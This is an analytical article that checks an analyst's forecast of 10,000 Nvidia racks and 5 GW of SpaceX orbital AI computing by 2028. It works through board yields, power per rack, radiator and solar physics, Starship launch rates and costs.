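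### Why the board is hard to make

Kessel's board has 84 layers of circuitry. ServerNews notes that high-end server motherboards normally have 15 to 20. Manufacturers build such a board by etching copper wiring onto thin insulating sheets, pressing the sheets together and drilling holes to connect the layers. The holes have to meet the right wiring on every layer. A fault deep inside usually can't be repaired, so a defect in one layer can ruin the whole board.

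A simple calculation shows why the number of layers matters so much. Suppose that each layer has a 99% chance of being free of defects, and that defects in different layers are independent. The share of usable boards is then 0.99 raised to the number of layers:

| Board | Layers | Usable boards |
|---|---|---|
| High-end server motherboard | 18 | 83% |
| Kessel | 84 | 43% |
| Kyber | 156 | 21% |

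The 99% is only an illustration, and real factories may do better or worse. At that rate, a manufacturer would throw away more than half of the Kessel boards it made, and Kyber's board would be about twice as wasteful. Cutting the number of layers nearly in half is therefore a real improvement over Kyber.

The drawback of SpaceX's smaller design is that it needs a more demanding material. Signals have to cross the board at very high speed without fading too much, so Kessel's board would use an insulating laminate of grade M10, which loses less of the signal than the M9 in the Kyber design. M10 is likely to cost more. SemiAnalysis considers it uncertain whether the smaller design will solve the manufacturing problem, according to IT之家. If it doesn't, the shortage of boards could delay every rack, since each needs one.

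### What SpaceX would buy from Nvidia

Nvidia normally sells its chips to rack builders on finished compute boards, but for Kessel, SpaceX plans to buy the packaged chips directly and choose its own suppliers for more of the other hardware. ServerNews says the GPUs, CPUs, switches and networking equipment would still come from Nvidia.

IT之家's headline calls this "de-Nvidia-ization", which is a bit strong, since Nvidia makes all the main chips. SpaceX gains control over the boards and the other parts, and possibly a lower price, but it takes over much of the design, testing and quality control that Nvidia would otherwise do. That control may be valuable for a rack that has to survive a launch, but the extra work adds more possible causes of delay.

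The arrangement may help explain how Pu and SemiAnalysis learned of Kessel at about the same time. More people know about a project when the customer buys the circuit board, connectors and cooling parts from separate companies than when it orders a finished system from Nvidia.

It is less clear how Kessel relates to the space computer that SpaceX and Nvidia had been developing together since at least August. Štreberi describes both companies as working on the flat layout, while SemiAnalysis presents Kessel as SpaceX's way of taking over work from Nvidia. Both could be describing the same machine, since a joint design doesn't determine who buys the parts. But what Nvidia has said about its space rack may not all apply to Kessel.

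### A rack for the ground as well as for orbit

According to Tom's Hardware, Kessel is only "in part" for orbital data centers, so SpaceX could use all 10,000 racks on the ground.

Its plans for the ground are large enough that an order for 10,000 Kessels would not be surprising even without Starmind. The Decoder estimated two million or more Rubin GPUs for close to 10 GW, which would fill about 28,000 racks, nearly three times Pu's number, though some of those racks will presumably be ordinary NVL72s.

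SpaceX may also find it easier to use a finished rack on the ground. Musk said in August that the company would build more power and cooling than its GPUs needed, so that it could install chips as they arrived. If that plan holds, a rack that is ready before its rocket could be installed in a data center right away and start earning money. But SpaceX would have a stronger reason to wait for a launch if power is short, as Musk suggested in October.

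Orders for parts that only a satellite needs, such as space-rated solar panels and large fold-out radiators, would be better evidence than a count of racks if the quantities matched the racks.

### How an estimate became a plan in the headlines

Some press coverage left Pu out of the headline, which made SpaceX appear to be the source of the forecast. HardverFokusz.hu's headline on 11 November translates as "SpaceX: 5 gigawatts of AI capacity in space by 2028". The subheading says that SpaceX would send 10,000 Nvidia racks into space and is aiming at a market of $28.5 trillion. Pu appears only in the first sentence of the article itself, which correctly attributes to him the view that SpaceX may build this capacity.

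The $28.5 trillion market figure makes the forecast look even more like a company plan, but it probably didn't come from Pu. Štreberi had already used it on 30 October in a headline about SpaceX's launch plans. HardverFokusz.hu combined it with Pu's estimate and Musk's remarks on cooling, so readers can't easily tell which numbers are SpaceX's own.

Štreberi's headline of 13 November, "SpaceX Starmind satellites: 5 GW of AI computing in orbit by 2028", has the same problem. It omits Pu's name and the word "could", though both are in the article's first sentence. EconoTimes was more careful, naming Pu in its headline, calling the 5 GW a forecast and warning that it exceeds the total from his rack figures.

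## The power per rack: why 10,000 racks do not give 5 GW on Pu's figures

Pu's total of 5 GW for 10,000 racks requires 500 kW per rack, or 6.9 kW for each of the 72 GPUs, including its share of the CPUs, switches and other electronics. His per-rack figures give 4.9 to 5.6 kW per GPU at peak and 3.9 kW on average. At those rates, 10,000 racks would draw 3.5 to 4 GW at peak and 2.8 GW on average, so his 5 GW total is 25 to 43% above the peak and 79% above the average.

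Peak power is probably the fairer comparison, because companies usually rate data centers on the ground by the most power they can use, as SpaceX does when it reports nameplate capacity. Even at peak power, the racks fall 1 to 1.5 GW short of 5 GW. For scale, SpaceX's entire ground capacity was 1.4 GW at the end of June.

Ordinary rounding doesn't explain the gap. If "about 10,000" racks meant 10,500 and each drew 400 kW, the total would be 4.2 GW, which rounds to 4, not 5.

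Other figures for a Starmind satellite's power are lower than Pu's. Musk raised the AI1's peak to about 250 kW on 16 July, but the upgraded satellite would average only about 160 kW, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute*, a post on a vendor's blog. The table applies each figure to Pu's 10,000 racks, assuming one rack per satellite.

| Power per rack | Where the figure comes from | Total for 10,000 racks | Racks needed for 5 GW |
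|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | SpaceX, average for AI1 | 1.2 GW | 41,700 |
| 150 kW | SpaceX, peak for AI1 | 1.5 GW | 33,300 |
| 175 kW | FUNDA, average per satellite | 1.75 GW | 28,600 |
| 250 kW | Musk, peak for AI1 after the July upgrade | 2.5 GW | 20,000 |
| 280 kW | Pu, average | 2.8 GW | 17,900 |
| 400 kW | Pu, top of his peak range | 4 GW | 12,500 |
| 500 kW | Pu's total divided by his racks | 5 GW | 10,000 |

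If Pu is right about the number of racks but the satellites resemble the upgraded AI1, SpaceX would have 2.5 GW in orbit by peak power and 1.6 GW by average power. So Pu's power per rack is too high, in addition to the inconsistency in his total.

### What 4,000 watts per GPU could mean

The 4,000 W that Pu reportedly assigned to each GPU could be a rating for the chip itself, in which case the rack figures are reasonably consistent. The GPUs would draw 288 kW at full load, leaving 62 to 112 kW of the rack's peak for everything else. In normal work the chips would run somewhat below their rating. For example, if the other parts drew a steady 60 kW, an average rack power of 280 kW would leave about 3.1 kW for each GPU, or 76% of the rating.

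The 4,000 W figure could also be the rack's average power divided by its number of GPUs, since 280 kW / 72 is about 3.9 kW. If so, it already includes the CPUs and switches and adds no evidence for the 280 kW.

*SpaceX Starmind sateliti* calls the 4,000 W a thermal design power and compares it with the power of Nvidia's GPUs on the ground, which suggests it is a chip rating. But the article is a second-hand account, and its writer could easily have mislabeled a figure per GPU. Either way, 4,000 W does not lead to 5 GW. A 500 kW rack whose GPUs drew 288 kW would need another 212 kW for its other electronics, almost three quarters as much as the GPUs draw.

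Pu may have scaled his numbers up from AI1. The ratio of peak to average power in SpaceX's published design is 150 to 120, or 1.25. The ratio of the low end of Pu's peak to his average, 350 to 280, is also 1.25. That could be a coincidence, since ratios of this size are common in computing. But if he did scale up AI1's numbers, his rack figures are based less on information from suppliers than his specialty would suggest.

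### How the ground rack compares

The best check on Pu's power figures is the ordinary Vera Rubin NVL72, which has the same chips and is reportedly rated at 156 to 227 kW. The range may be wide because operators can set a lower power limit and accept slower chips.

At 227 kW each, 10,000 racks would use 2.3 GW, and reaching 5 GW would take about 22,000 racks. Pu's average is 23% above the top of the ground rack's range, and his peak is 54 to 76% above it. His total requires 500 kW per rack, more than twice the top of that range. His 72 GPUs at 4,000 W each would alone use more power than the whole ground rack.

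Basenor reports that in July Musk raised AI1's peak power to around 250 kW so that the satellite could carry a full rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. That is slightly more than the ground rack's 227 kW, about what one would expect if SpaceX planned to run the chips much as Nvidia's other customers do. A satellite with that peak could not run Pu's rack at full power, or even at his average.

If SpaceX ran the chips faster in orbit, their power would rise much more than their speed, because running a chip faster usually takes a higher voltage as well as more switching. A common rule of thumb is that power grows with the cube of the clock speed. Going from 227 to 400 kW per rack, or 76% more power, would then make the chips only about 21% faster.

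That seems like a poor trade on a satellite, where each extra kilowatt needs more solar panel and radiator area. In *To Boldly Go*, a SemiAnalysis report on the economics of orbital computing, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) expect orbital data centers to move in the opposite direction, toward smaller, more efficient chips like those in Tesla's cars.

SpaceX might still accept a heavier satellite to get a fifth more work out of its GPUs if launches became cheap enough, because GPUs cost much more than the equipment around them. Musk pointed out this difference in cost in August, when New Project Media reported his plans for the ground. But Pu's forecast covers the period in which SpaceX would still be trying to make launches that cheap.

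### Ways in which the total could still be right

The press accounts may not convey what Pu meant by "5 GW" or "10,000 racks." Several explanations are possible, but neither he nor SpaceX has confirmed any.

The total could reach 5 GW with more than 10,000 racks. It would take 12,500 racks at Pu's peak of 400 kW each, about 14,300 at 350 kW, or about 17,900 at his average of 280 kW. Rounding 12,500 down to "about 10,000" would be careless but possible, while 17,900 is too far from 10,000 for rounding to explain the difference.

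The satellite's other equipment is very unlikely to explain the gap. It would have to add 100 to 150 kW to the rack's peak, as much as AI1's whole computer drew in the June design. AI1's panels produced 150 kW in total, the same as its computer's peak, so SpaceX made no large separate allowance for other equipment.

Battery charging also adds little to the power each rack needs. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit spends up to 35 minutes a day in Earth's shadow. A rack drawing 280 kW would use 163 kilowatt-hours in that time. Recharging the batteries over the other 23.4 hours would take about 7 kW, plus some losses.

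The 5 GW could be the rated output of all the solar panels, which has to exceed the computers' average draw. Each satellite would then need 500 kW of panels for an average draw of 280 kW, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio for AI1 in June was 1.25, which would give Pu's fleet 3.5 GW of panels. The October design has at least 250 kW of panels for an average draw of 160 to 210 kW. Its highest ratio on those figures is about 1.6, which would give the fleet 4.4 GW.

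This explanation gets closer to 5 GW than the others do without changing the number of racks. A designer might also fit extra panels because solar cells weaken with age. But EconoTimes describes the 5 GW as AI capacity, so for this explanation to be right, either Pu described the capacity of the solar panels as computing capacity or his readers misunderstood him.

Pu's power figures might describe only the first Kessel racks, with more powerful ones to follow. To reach 5 GW, the 10,000 racks would still have to average 500 kW each. If the first 3,000 satellites had AI1's upgraded peak of 250 kW, the other 7,000 would need to peak at about 607 kW each. The largest figure in the press for a future Starmind satellite is 400 kW. SpaceX would have to launch thousands of a much larger model, which it has not described, before the end of 2028. Putting two racks on one satellite wouldn't help, because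 Pu counted racks, not satellites.

Pu may have taken the number of racks from suppliers and the total power from somewhere else, such as half of Musk's 10 GW for the end of 2028, without checking that the two figures agreed. Or he may have made an arithmetic error, or kept a total from an earlier draft in which each rack drew more power.

A mismatch of this kind seems the most likely explanation, mainly because the alternatives require either unusual definitions or hardware that nobody has announced. If so, the number of racks can stand, and the sensible correction is to replace the 5 GW with the 2.8 to 4 GW that his other figures give. That range still assumes a rack that uses far more power than the one on the ground, and a satellite that can power and cool it.

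### Getting rid of the heat

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate at which each side of a radiator sheds heat:

P = εσAT⁴

*P* is the heat radiated in watts, *A* is the area of that side in square meters, and *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, *ε*, measures how well the surface radiates on a scale from 0 to 1, and *σ* is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

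The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a radiator at 63 °C sheds about 73% more heat than the same radiator at 20 °C. A satellite designer therefore wants the radiator to run as hot as the chips allow.

On 3 November, a week before Pu's forecast, Musk said that an aluminum radiator facing away from the Sun could easily shed about 1,300 watts per square meter. He was defending Starmind against critics, including a philosophy professor at Utrecht University who had called orbital data centers extremely unlikely because heat can leave them only by radiation. IT之家's *马斯克回应太空AI数据中心散热质疑* (2026) cautions that the figure is Musk's claim, not a measurement from orbit, and that the result depends on the radiator's temperature, emissivity and area.

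According to the formula, a radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 that sheds heat from both sides reaches the claimed 1,300 watts per square meter at about 63 °C, ignoring heat from the Sun and Earth. If only one side radiates, it has to be at about 126 °C.

The difference matters because heat flows from hot to cold. The coolant must be cooler than the chips, and the radiator cooler than the coolant, unless the satellite carries a heat pump, which uses still more electricity. In a January post that 瓦砾村夫 quotes, Musk talked of designing GPUs to run at about 370 kelvins, or 97 °C. Without a heat pump, a radiator at 63 °C could cool such a chip, but one at 126 °C couldn't.

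So Musk's number is reasonable if it counts the heat from both sides of each square meter of panel. AI1's radiator does emit heat from both sides. According to 瓦砾村夫, such panels usually point their thin edge toward the Sun, which keeps sunlight off both faces.

"Easily" is more doubtful, because Musk based the figure on a radiator that mostly faces the background of deep space, about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and a satellite in low orbit is also close to the warm Earth. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* gives an expected altitude of around 600 kilometers. At that height, Earth fills roughly 30% of the whole sky around the satellite.

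A reader commenting on Forethought's article calculated that a radiator at 20 °C would emit 770 watts per square meter and absorb 248, leaving a net of 522, compared with the article's 633. The author accepted part of the correction but thought the true net figure would be above 633, because the radiator's view of Earth changes with the orbit.

If the reader's 248 watts is right, a two-sided radiator would have to emit about 1,550 watts to shed a net 1,300, so it would have to run at 78 °C instead of 63 °C. That leaves 19 degrees between the radiator and a chip at 97 °C, compared with 34 degrees in Musk's simpler picture. The heat has to pass through the chip's packaging, a cold plate, the coolant and the radiator's metal within that margin, which may be possible but needs careful engineering.

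### The radiator that Pu's rack would need

AI1's 110 square meters of radiator are about right for a 150 kW computer. The next table gives the radiator area required for Pu's figures at Musk's rate. It also shows how hot a two-sided radiator would get if SpaceX kept the area at 110 square meters but increased the heat it had to shed, again ignoring heat from the Sun and Earth.

| Power | Radiator area at 1,300 W/m² | Temperature with only 110 m² | Solar panel area at 250 W/m² |
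|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kW | 115 m² | 67 °C | 600 m² |
| 280 kW | 215 m² | 124 °C | 1,120 m² |
| 400 kW | 308 m² | 161 °C | 1,600 m² |
| 500 kW | 385 m² | 186 °C | 2,000 m² |

AI1's radiator is too small for Pu's rack, even at the rack's average power. The same radiator could handle the upgraded AI1's average of 160 kW, which would bring it to about 72 °C, but a sustained 250 kW would heat it to 113 °C, hotter than the chips. SpaceX must therefore have planned either a larger radiator or peaks short enough for the coolant and metal to absorb the extra heat. If Pu's peak is also brief, his rack might need only a little more than the 215 square meters of radiator required for its average power, which would still be about twice the area of AI1's.

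Engineers and analysts disagree about how hard this is. Angeris (2026), in *Cooling in space*, initially wondered whether cooling was a fundamental limit on orbital data centers, but concluded that it was "definitely doable". Shaun Maguire, a physicist and partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, went further in the post that Musk answered on 3 November. He argued that almost all the difficulty lies in getting mass into orbit cheaply, and that cooling would then be simpler than on the ground.

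Maguire proposed a loop of ammonia that boils near the chips and releases its heat into a large piece of aluminum, with differences in density driving the flow. Denser fluid doesn't sink in free fall, so a real loop would need a pump or a wick. AI1's design includes backup pumps.

Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the space company Rendezvous Robotics, was less optimistic at a conference in June. She compared the servers to "little volcanoes" and said it was really hard to remove their heat, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Nishball and colleagues call cooling the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit.

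Their example is the International Space Station, whose radiators cost $340 million to $500 million and could cool only half of a GB300 rack. They put the radiator area at 325 square meters, not the 422 that Tom's Hardware reports. That works out to 215 watts per square meter, about a sixth of Musk's figure. Much of the difference comes from temperature, since a radiator for people and ordinary electronics has to run much cooler than one for hot chips.

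The station's price is a poor guide to SpaceX's costs, since the design is about 30 years old and Nishball and colleagues acknowledge that it includes a lot of waste. But costs must fall far below that price, because at the station's price per square meter, each rack's 308-square-meter radiator would cost over $300 million.

These views are more compatible than they sound. The physics allows a 400 kW satellite, and Google has already run its own AI chips on a prototype satellite and received the results, according to 瓦砾村夫. One can accept both points and still doubt that SpaceX will have 10,000 large, cheap, leak-proof radiators in orbit by the end of 2028.

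### The solar panels

Musk said in the same November post that a satellite's solar panels should cover about five times the area of its radiators. The June design fits this rule, with a panel area 5.5 times its radiator area.

A satellite with 280 kW of panels would need 1,120 square meters of them, nearly twice the area in the June design. That would supply Pu's average but leave nothing for pumps or lasers, and batteries would have to supply the peaks. Musk announced 250 kW or more of panels for AI1 in October, which is not far below 280 kW, so Pu's average looks more achievable than his peak in terms of power. Supplying 400 kW continuously would take 1,600 square meters, and 500 kW would take 2,000, about the area of eight tennis courts. At 2,000 square meters each, 10,000 satellites would need 20 square kilometers of panels.

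Better panels could shrink these areas. At the 550 watts per square meter that Musk hopes for, 500 kW would need only about 910 square meters. But sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so the panels would have to convert 40% of it into electricity, compared with 18% at the current figure. A solar cell made from a single material can't convert much more than a third, so SpaceX would need cells with layers of different materials. Satellite makers already use these cells, but they cost far more than ordinary silicon.

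With today's panels, the extra area also adds weight. Musk expects solar panels to make up most of a Starmind satellite's mass, so a 500 kW version would probably weigh several times as much as the June design, and each Starship could carry far fewer of them.

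## Building and launching 10,000 racks by the end of 2028

Pu's 10,000 racks need 720,000 Rubin GPUs, which Nvidia could probably supply. The Decoder estimates that SpaceX's plan to add about 10 GW on the ground in 2027 would take two million or more GPUs. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider an even larger ground plan possible, so they must expect Nvidia to deliver the chips. Nvidia also sells to most of SpaceX's competitors, so its total output would have to be well above two million, and Pu's 720,000 would be a modest share.

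SpaceX might not want to send that many chips to orbit. SemiAnalysis expects the shortage of power on the ground to ease between 2027 and 2029, but doesn't expect the chip shortage to ease until after 2032, according to 钛媒体's December article in Chinese, *贵3倍也要上天，国际巨头押注太空算力到底在赌什么？*. The article carries a notice saying AI generated its content. If SemiAnalysis is right, SpaceX could have enough power on the ground in 2028 but too few chips, the opposite of the conditions that favor Starmind.

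SpaceX's lenders may also object. 钛媒体 cites press reports from 20 November that some lenders in a financing of about $44 billion wanted a clause forbidding SpaceX to launch the AI chips it had pledged as collateral. They could not repossess a chip in orbit if SpaceX defaulted. Such a clause would still let SpaceX buy other racks for Starmind with its own cash, but it would make racks for orbit harder to finance than racks for the ground.

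### FUNDA's estimate of 6,000 racks

The main alternative to Pu's forecast comes from FUNDA, which assumes that the 6,000 racks in its reported order for 2027 go on satellites averaging 175 kW, for a total of 1.05 GW. In FUNDA's optimistic case, about 1 GW is working in orbit by the end of 2028.

The evidence for the order is thin. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* presented it as fact on 8 November, without naming a source, and said the racks were designated for a space data center. Three days later, EconoTimes attributed the order to FUNDA and called it unverified. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) used the same 175 kW per satellite, but may have taken the number from FUNDA. Even if the order is real, some of the 6,000 racks could be for Memphis or Texas, since SpaceX also intends to use Kessel on the ground.

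If FUNDA is right about the factory, Pu's number of racks looks achievable. Building 6,000 racks from the end of product introduction in May 2027 through December means building about 860 a month. At that pace, the manufacturer would complete the 10,000th in May 2028, more than seven months before the end of the year.

FUNDA and Pu therefore disagree more about how long it will take to get the satellites working in orbit than about how fast they can be built. At 175 kW each, about 5,700 satellites provide 1 GW. In FUNDA's optimistic case, SpaceX doesn't have that many working until the end of 2028, a year after the last of them leaves the factory.

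### How many satellites fit on a Starship

Pu's scenario has two Starship launches a week in the second half of 2027, or 52 launches. The accounts of his post don't give a launch rate for 2028, but the same rate would add 104 launches, for a total of 156. To put 10,000 satellites in orbit, SpaceX would have to carry about 64 on each launch. Starship is designed to carry 100 tons, so each satellite could weigh about 1.6 tons, including the rack, solar panels, radiators, batteries and thrusters.

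That is very little for the satellite that Pu's rack needs. Nvidia's space rack weighs about half a ton, so a similar one would leave 1.1 tons for everything else. At an average of 280 kW, the satellite needs about 1,120 square meters of solar panel and 215 square meters of radiator. Even if the satellite had no other parts, its panels and radiators could weigh only about 0.8 kilograms per square meter, as much as a stack of ten sheets of printer paper. The radiators on the International Space Station weigh more than 6 tons, according to 钛媒体. Spread over the 422 square meters that Tom's Hardware reports, that is at least 14 kilograms per square meter. SpaceX would need to improve on that about 18-fold, though it can certainly do much better than a 30-year-old design for a crewed station.

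Starlink gives another indication of the mass. 张 quotes Johnsen describing the computing satellites as essentially enlarged Starlink V3 satellites, the new generation that SpaceX launches on Starship. Johnsen also said that one Starship load of V3 satellites would add as much capacity as 20 Falcon 9 launches today. *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026) reproduces SpaceX's own figure that 26 V3 satellites equal about 10 Falcon 9 launches. Together, these figures imply a full load of about 52 V3 satellites. If mass limits the load, each weighs about 1.9 tons, and an enlarged version carrying a full rack should weigh more than that, not 1.6 tons.

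The best company figure for estimating a Starmind satellite's mass is the 100 kW per ton in SpaceX's prospectus. This is an assumption for the long-term plan, and AI1 may not reach it. At that ratio, a satellite with the current AI1's 250 kW peak would weigh 2.5 tons, and one with Pu's average of 280 kW would weigh 2.8 tons.

A SemiAnalysis example that 钛媒体 describes implies a less favorable figure. In it, a small orbital computer draws 30.5 kW and costs $1.6 million to launch. SemiAnalysis puts current launch prices at $1,400 to $2,700 per kilogram. If it used those prices in the example, the computer and its share of the satellite weigh 590 to 1,140 kilograms, which works out to 27 to 51 kW per ton. The top of that range is half of what SpaceX assumes.

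| Basis for the estimate | Tons per satellite | Satellites per launch | Launches for 10,000 | Launches a week, July 2027 to December 2028 | Launches a week, 2028 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu's launch pace, worked backward | 1.6 | 64 | 156 | 2 | 3 |
| 250 kW at SpaceX's 100 kW per ton | 2.5 | 40 | 250 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 280 kW at SpaceX's 100 kW per ton | 2.8 | 35 | 286 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| As many as the V3 satellites on recent flights | up to 3.8 | 26 | 385 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
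| 280 kW at 51 kW per ton | 5.4 | 18 | 556 | 7.1 | 10.7 |

The 280 kW row is the fairest test of Pu's forecast because it combines his average power with SpaceX's ratio. In that row, SpaceX needs almost four launches a week from July 2027, nearly twice the pace in Pu's scenario. The dates in the last column are more realistic, since SpaceX plans to launch the first batch of AI1 satellites only at the end of 2027, according to 钛媒体. If nearly all the satellites go up in 2028, SpaceX needs five or six launches a week all year.

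At 100 kW per ton, 156 launches of 100 tons each carry 1.56 GW, no matter how SpaceX divides the load into satellites. SpaceX would need 500 launches to carry 5 GW.

The true number of launches is probably higher, because the 100-ton figure applies to low Earth orbit in general. A rocket carries less to a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes over the poles, because it gets no help from Earth's eastward rotation. Folded panels and radiators may also fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit.

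### Starship's record in 2026

Starship flew four times in 2026 before the start of December, and SpaceX planned a fifth flight for the middle of the month.

| Flight | Date | Days since the last flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 May | – | Suborbital; engines failed as the booster tried to return |
| 13 | 24 July | 63 | Suborbital; the booster hit the water hard |
| 14 | 28 September | 66 | First flight to orbit, with 26 Starlink V3 satellites |
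| 15 | 13 November | 46 | 26 more satellites; ship caught, booster lost |
| 16 | 16 December at the earliest | 33 | 26 satellites planned |

Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reported that Flight 12 was the first flight of the current Version 3 rocket. The rocket has improved quickly since then. Flight 14 lost one of the upper stage's six engines on the way up but still reached orbit and released its satellites, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026). Flight 15 stayed up for 22 hours. By early December, Starship had put 52 working satellites into orbit, fewer than Pu's scenario requires on each launch.

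If Flight 16 launches in mid-December, as 林 (2026) reports in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*, the gap between flights will have roughly halved since the summer. Extending that trend would bring two launches a week around the middle of 2028, a year after Musk's target, and about 150 launches by the end of that year. That is close to Pu's 156, so his number of launches isn't absurd. But more than half of the 150 would come in the second half of 2028, leaving little room for delays, and the trend rests on four gaps, one of which depends on a planned launch date. The early gains also came from debugging a new rocket, and further gains would have to come from flying the same rockets repeatedly.

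SpaceX has demonstrated the parts of Starship reuse separately, but not together. It has caught three boosters and reflown two of them, by its own count in David, though Spaceflight Now counts four catches. All were from an older version. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) reports that the first Version 3 booster SpaceX tried to catch, on Flight 15, diverted to the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm. Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026) reports that the booster exploded.

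Catching the upper stage, or ship, was the larger achievement of that flight, because the ship returns from a much greater height and at a much higher speed than the booster. SpaceX had never tried to catch one before. The company still has to inspect, repair and refly a ship, and Wall points out that it has not yet reflown either stage quickly.

Without reuse, two launches a week means building two complete rockets a week. Each rocket has 39 engines, so the 156 launches would use up more than 6,000. If SpaceX could fly each rocket again after four weeks, eight boosters and eight ships, plus spares, would be enough for that pace. The forecast therefore depends on fast reuse by the middle of 2027. Johnsen was less specific in June, when he expected SpaceX to recover ships and begin reusing them quickly "in the next few years".

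Launch pads look like a smaller problem. In September SpaceX had two in Texas and three under construction in Florida. It would need to finish two of those three to reach the four that Pu expects by the end of 2027. *'Things are going super well at 39A'* (Wall, 2026) reported in October that the first Florida launch might be only a few months away.

SpaceX already has approval or clearance for about 145 launches a year, which would not cover the 286 in the table if most of them fall in 2028. Individual flights may also have to wait for regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration had to close an investigation into the Flight 12 mishap before the next launch, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16*. NextLiftoff's *Starship Flight 15 (Starlink Group 31-2) launch date* reports that the license for Flight 15 came through only about three hours before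 the launch window opened.

Such pauses have little effect when a rocket flies every two months, but at two launches a week, a seven-week investigation would mean missing 14 flights, or about 900 of Pu's satellites. Regulators may become quicker as Starship's record improves, and any schedule of this kind would presumably require them to.

**Other cargo.** Starmind also has to share the rocket with Starlink. Both flights to orbit so far carried Starlink satellites, and so will Flight 16. SpaceX wants to launch 100,000 V3 satellites, which would take more than 1,900 launches even with 52 on each. Starlink already has paying customers, so SpaceX has a good reason to launch its satellites first.

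NASA will also need Starship launches in this period. It plans to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship in 2028, and each landing takes several tanker flights to refuel the lander in orbit. NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* lists a test of the lander, launching from Florida in June 2027 at the earliest, just before Pu's two launches a week would begin.

Musk's long-term target is 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour. If SpaceX were close to that path in 2028, it could easily spare a few hundred launches for Starmind. But nothing in its 2026 record is close to that path yet.

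### Building the satellites

SpaceX builds satellites faster than any other company. Spaceflight Now's headlines put its 50th Starlink mission of 2026 on 30 May, and typical missions around then carried 24 to 29 satellites. That implies SpaceX launched 1,200 to 1,450 satellites in five months, or 56 to 68 a week. Its factory may have made somewhat more or fewer in that time.

To build Pu's 10,000 satellites in the 18 months from July 2027, SpaceX would have to make 128 a week, about twice that rate, or 192 a week if it built them all in 2028. Doubling or tripling a satellite factory's output in two years is hard but not unheard of, and the basic design borrows a lot from Starlink, including the laser links and thrusters. But SpaceX would also have to keep making Starlink satellites.

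Counting satellites also understates the work, because these would be much larger. At 2.8 tons each, 10,000 would weigh 28,000 tons. Musk said in June that SpaceX launched about 2,500 tons a year in total, so the fleet would equal about 11 years of its cargo at that rate. Most of the added weight would be solar panels and radiators, which are simpler than antennas and easier to mass-produce. But the large fold-out radiator has no Starlink equivalent at this scale, and starting production in late 2027 would leave little time to discover problems with it.

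钛媒体 reports that SpaceX plans to test a prototype in early 2027. That leaves perhaps nine months to fix any problems found in the prototype before the first production satellites launch. This seems reasonable for a first batch of a few dozen satellites. Starting to make 128 a week on the same schedule is much riskier, because a fault that appears after a few months in orbit could already be in more than a thousand satellites.

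### What it would cost

In the SemiAnalysis example, 16 GPUs of Nvidia's previous generation cost about $1 million with their servers. A rack of 72 would cost roughly $4.5 million at that price, and Rubin racks may well cost more. Computing hardware for 2.8 GW would cost about $72 billion at Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt.

Andrew McCalip, an aerospace engineer quoted by 钛媒体, puts the cost of the rest of the satellite at close to $1,000 per kilogram. The launches would cost $39 billion at today's lowest price of about $1,400 per kilogram, or $7 billion at $250 per kilogram, the price SemiAnalysis thinks Starship must reach for orbital computing to become much cheaper.

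| For 10,000 satellites of 2.8 tons | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | $45 billion | $72 billion |
| Satellites without their racks | $23 billion | $23 billion |
| Launches | $7 billion | $39 billion |
| Total | $75 billion | $134 billion |

The total equals one to two years of SpaceX's capital spending at its 2026 rate. SpaceX could probably raise that much if investors believed in the plan. The low estimate assumes a launch price that depends on fast reuse, and SpaceX would probably still be paying more in 2028.

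The same racks would earn more on the ground, so it is hard to see why SpaceX would spend the money in orbit. SemiAnalysis calculated in June that its example computer would cost $4.1 million in orbit and $1.4 million on the ground. Spread over the equipment's working life, that comes to $8.64 per GPU per hour in orbit, 3.6 times the $2.37 on the ground. The GPUs cost nearly the same in both places, but launch, solar panels, cooling and radiation protection add $3.1 million in orbit, while the equivalent building and equipment on the ground cost $380,000.

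The satellite's shorter life widens the gap. SemiAnalysis writes off the satellite over five years and the building over 15. It also adds 26% for spare capacity in orbit, compared with 5% on the ground, because nobody can repair a satellite.

SpaceX argues that reuse will make computing in orbit cheaper than on the ground. Johnsen expects launch costs per kilogram to fall to a tenth of Falcon's once SpaceX recovers and quickly reuses the ship. He also argues that solar panels for space are cheaper to make because they need no protective glass, and that satellites need no land. He says costs on the ground are rising, while silicon, a satellite's largest expense, keeps getting cheaper.

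By SemiAnalysis's estimates, cheaper launches alone would not make computing in orbit as cheap as on the ground. Cutting the $1.6 million launch cost by 90% would bring the orbital computer down to about $2.7 million, still nearly twice the cost on the ground, and even a free launch would leave it at $2.5 million. SpaceX would also have to make the satellite far cheaper. Mass production might do that, but only after SpaceX has built a great many. In Forethought's model, orbit becomes cheaper than the ground at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, so the disagreement is mainly about the price of the satellite.

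Most of the forecasts that 钛媒体 collects put the crossover well after 2028:

- SemiAnalysis expects orbit to cost about 30% more in the early 2030s and to match the ground around 2040. If ground construction stays constrained while chip production keeps growing, it thinks parity could come in the early 2030s.
- The consulting firm Bain expects orbit to gain the advantage in the mid-2030s at the earliest.
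- Boston Consulting Group, another consulting firm, expects orbit to win 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing market by 2040, but finds that it remains more expensive even in the best case.
- Google says launches must fall to about $200 per kilogram, and expects that in the 2030s.

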